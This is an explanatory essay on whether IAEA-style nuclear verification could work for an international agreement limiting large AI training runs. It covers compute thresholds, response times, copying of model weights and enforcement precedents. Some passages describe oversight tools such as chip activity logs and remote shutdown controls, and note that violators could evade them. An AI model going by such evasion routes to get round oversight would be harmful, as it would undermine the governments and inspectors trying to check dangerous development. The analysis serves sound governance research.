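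People might reveal what inspectors cannot find, as an exile group did in Iran's case. Baker and colleagues say governments could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews without new technology. They also describe chips that record their own activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure a data centre's power use. They expect that violators could get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

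Companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal their models. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could put soft covers over its warheads so that the other's inspectors could count them without seeing the design. Checking a model is harder, because inspectors may need information about the software itself. Baker and colleagues propose running tests inside secure computers that release only the result, at its simplest a yes or no.

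### Why capability is harder to measure than mass

Inspectors can know how many chips a developer has without knowing what its models can do. The IAEA can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the result with 25 kg of uranium-235, an amount that will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is today. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. Researchers are learning how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

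Proposed treaties therefore limit the number of operations used in training. The right limit is uncertain, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its own thresholds as guesses that need more study. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, and each reduction could start a new argument.

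Even perfect enforcement of such a limit would not prove that the permitted models were safe. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq. Before 1991 it judged its performance mainly by whether inspectors met their inspection goals, and in Iraq they met all of them, according to von Knebel.

An agency could also test models directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes independent tests during and after training, for example to see whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This would measure the danger more directly than counting operations. But a model could pass because the testers failed to bring out a dangerous ability.

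### A month to train a model

Several governments have chosen about 10²⁶ operations as the point at which extra rules apply to a model. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. The training time is:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

The H100 came out in 2022, and newer chips are faster. If a 2026 chip sustains four times as many operations, the same run takes just over seven days.

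The fastest international response in the nuclear cases was to Iraq in 1991, when about three months passed between the first inspection and binding Security Council action on the breach. In that time, the developer could complete three consecutive training runs on the older chips, or twelve on the faster ones. The Board made its finding against Iran in June 2025 and reported to the Security Council in September 2026. In those fifteen months, the developer could complete 15 runs on the older chips, or more than 60 on the faster ones.

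Faster procedures would help, but perhaps not enough. Goldschmidt's plan for automatic responses to nuclear breaches allows 60 days for each of its first two steps, long enough for two runs even on the older chips. The draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has much shorter deadlines, but its limits for acknowledging a complaint, explaining the activity and opening the site total seven and a half days, slightly longer than the run on faster chips.

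The comparison may overstate the problem, because training is only the last part of a large project. A developer first has to buy the chips, build or rent a data centre and plan the run. If the rules required notice before training, inspectors could start their checks early, and continuous monitoring might expose an unauthorised run on its first day. Inspectors would have much less warning if the developer already had a large data centre doing lawful work.

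Brundage compares AI with the 2015 Iran deal, which was meant to keep breakout time at about a year. The most dangerous AI work might also take months, but he thinks some important changes could take hours or even seconds. For example, a company might switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Inspectors would have little chance of stopping that in time, even if they were already on site.

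Governments might therefore want a way to stop work before they reach a final judgement. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors faced with ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, then investigate with more intrusive methods. In an emergency, they could demand that the developer turn off some or all of its chips until the investigation ended. This would be expensive, but the developer could turn the chips back on if the suspicion proved wrong.

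An agency that can demand that work stop may lack the power to enforce the demand. In 1994 North Korea kept unloading its reactor while the Security Council urged it to preserve the evidence. Chips might have built-in controls that let outsiders shut them down, but whoever held those controls could abuse them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would reduce the risk of abuse, but it could give each party a veto.

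### No finding against a permanent member

The IAEA's Board has never found a permanent member of the Security Council in noncompliance, but it has had little occasion to judge them because all five accept inspections only voluntarily. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both permanent members, so the Board's record cannot show how an AI agency would treat a breach by either country.

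The closest precedents come from other treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States and Russia inspected each other under New START and settled disputes by consensus in a joint commission. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022. The United States declared it noncompliant in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so.

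The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, and later withdrew from it. The main penalty either side could impose on the other was to stop honouring its own commitments. Baker and colleagues list the same response among the options for an AI agreement. The threat may deter a breach, since the violator would lose the other side's restraint. If it fails, both sides are free to do what the agreement was meant to prevent.

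The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for chemical weapons, also depends on the Security Council for serious penalties. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Council, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). As of November 2024, Wasil wrote, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into Russia, although the United States had determined that year that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

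An AI agreement among fewer countries might allow stronger inspections. The Effective Altruism Forum post *who watches the watchers what arms control history tells us* argues that agreements between two countries have usually allowed more thorough inspection than broad ones. It warns that an AI agency could let most countries complain but leave the actual inspections to the few that own the chips. The OPCW is a partial exception, because it has nearly universal membership and can inspect any member at short notice. However, Russia's protection of Syria shows that even broad inspection powers do not guarantee that violators will be penalized.

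### Removing plutonium, copying weights

Once inspectors and other governments had removed or destroyed the key material and equipment in Iraq and Libya, either country would have needed new supplies to start again.

The essential part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored as a computer file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The two-terabyte drive that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate sold for $90 in 2024 and could hold 14 copies of that model, or one copy of a model with a trillion weights.

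The IAEA's main accounting method checks whether nuclear material is missing, such as 8 kg of plutonium from a store. This does not work for AI model files, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could delete every copy they found and still not know whether another existed.

Someone could also steal a model from its developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. When the paper appeared in July 2025, no company met level three, at which it could probably stop organised cybercriminals or its own staff from stealing the weights. A government that kept its promises could therefore still lose a dangerous model to someone who had made no such promises.

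Nuclear programmes are not fully reversible either. Iraqi scientists kept documents and equipment, and the bombing of Iran's plants did not destroy its enriched uranium. A stolen model needs chips to run, and serving millions of people or running thousands of copies takes a large data centre. Closing these data centres would limit how widely a violator could use a banned model, but it might not stop a small group from running one copy, which could be enough for some kinds of misuse.

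A late penalty could achieve less against a banned AI model than against a nuclear program. Sanctions on Iran took years to work, but in 2015 Iran could still ship out most of its enriched uranium and remove centrifuges. A government that gave in to pressure after training a banned model could hand over its chips and delete its files, but other countries would have to trust that it had kept no copy. An AI agency would therefore have more reason than the IAEA to intervene before the work was complete.

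### What a training ban would leave in place

Safeguards let states keep their enrichment plants, and a ban on very large training runs would similarly let developers keep their chips and skilled staff. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer lawfully stops at 9 × 10²⁵. If it can later resume the run, it will need less than three days on the older chips to reach the limit. Iran was in a similar position with uranium enriched to 60%, because most of the work needed to reach weapons grade was already complete.

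However, limits on uranium enrichment are tied more closely to danger than limits on AI training are. Uranium enriched to 4% cannot make a bomb, while uranium enriched to 90% is well suited to one. No comparable change is known to happen when an AI model's training passes 10²⁶ operations. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, whereas even an old and simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Crossing an AI limit might therefore add little danger, and a model just below the limit might already be dangerous.

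Governments could reduce latency by limiting the chips as well as the training. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on each owner's total computing power would be simpler to verify, because inspectors would only have to look for undeclared chips, not to know what the declared ones were doing. The Iran deal similarly limited the number of centrifuges. Governments could also lock chips into small groups that can run existing models but are impractical for training large ones. These measures would give governments more warning, but would restrict many harmless uses and leave the developers' knowledge in place.

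Baker and colleagues doubt that any such limit could work indefinitely, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous and training methods are improving. They see verification mainly as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. Wasil likewise thinks the aim should be to gain time for safety research, not to delay AI permanently.

The nuclear cases give some support to this more modest aim. The 1994 agreement with North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, and Iran kept to the main limits of its 2015 deal until 2019. Both agreements broke down before governments had settled the underlying disputes. A temporary AI agreement could also break down for political reasons before researchers had finished their work.

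### Arguments about the analogy

Some specialists rejected the comparison as soon as it became popular. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two technologies were too different. In the same month, Stewart (2023) objected in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that countries act together only after they agree that a threat is credible. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities when governments created the IAEA, whereas it was much less clear how AI might cause a catastrophe.

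*Domestic frontier AI regulation* replies that independent tests of AI models can provide the missing evidence. Tests might persuade governments that a danger exists, but the governments might still disagree on how to respond. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument that the superpowers agreed to the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop more countries from getting them. On that view, governments need to share an interest in restraint as well as a fear of the danger.

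Horowitz and Kahn make a broader objection. They describe the nuclear system as a kind of export cartel, which works because its members control materials that others cannot easily obtain. They doubt that chips will stay scarce enough to play the same role. Chinese companies could learn to make better chips, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the UN's civil aviation agency.

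*Domestic frontier AI regulation* responds that a finished model may be only software, but making one requires expensive equipment and a lot of energy. The paper estimated that, if past trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's and about 5 gigawatts of power. A project of that size would be hard to hide, which answers the objection for the most powerful new models, but not for older or smaller ones that people can already copy. The case for an IAEA-style agency is therefore much stronger if its job is to monitor the largest projects than if it has to permanently prevent everyone from obtaining a capability.

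Control over the chip supply might also make penalties more effective. Miller found that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that relied on the United States from pursuing nuclear weapons, while isolated governments pursued them anyway. North Korea could mine its own uranium, but very few countries can make advanced chips. If suppliers agreed in advance to cut off any country that broke the rules, most governments would have a lot to lose. The threat would be weaker against a country that made its own chips or had already bought enough.

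Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about verification, though not about whether countries would agree to a treaty or enforce it. That optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

The IAEA started with small reactors and gained much wider powers only after its failure in Iraq. Iraq did not get a bomb during the delay, because war interrupted its programme and inspectors could then dismantle what remained. If an AI agency also gained stronger powers only after a serious failure, the model involved might already have been copied.
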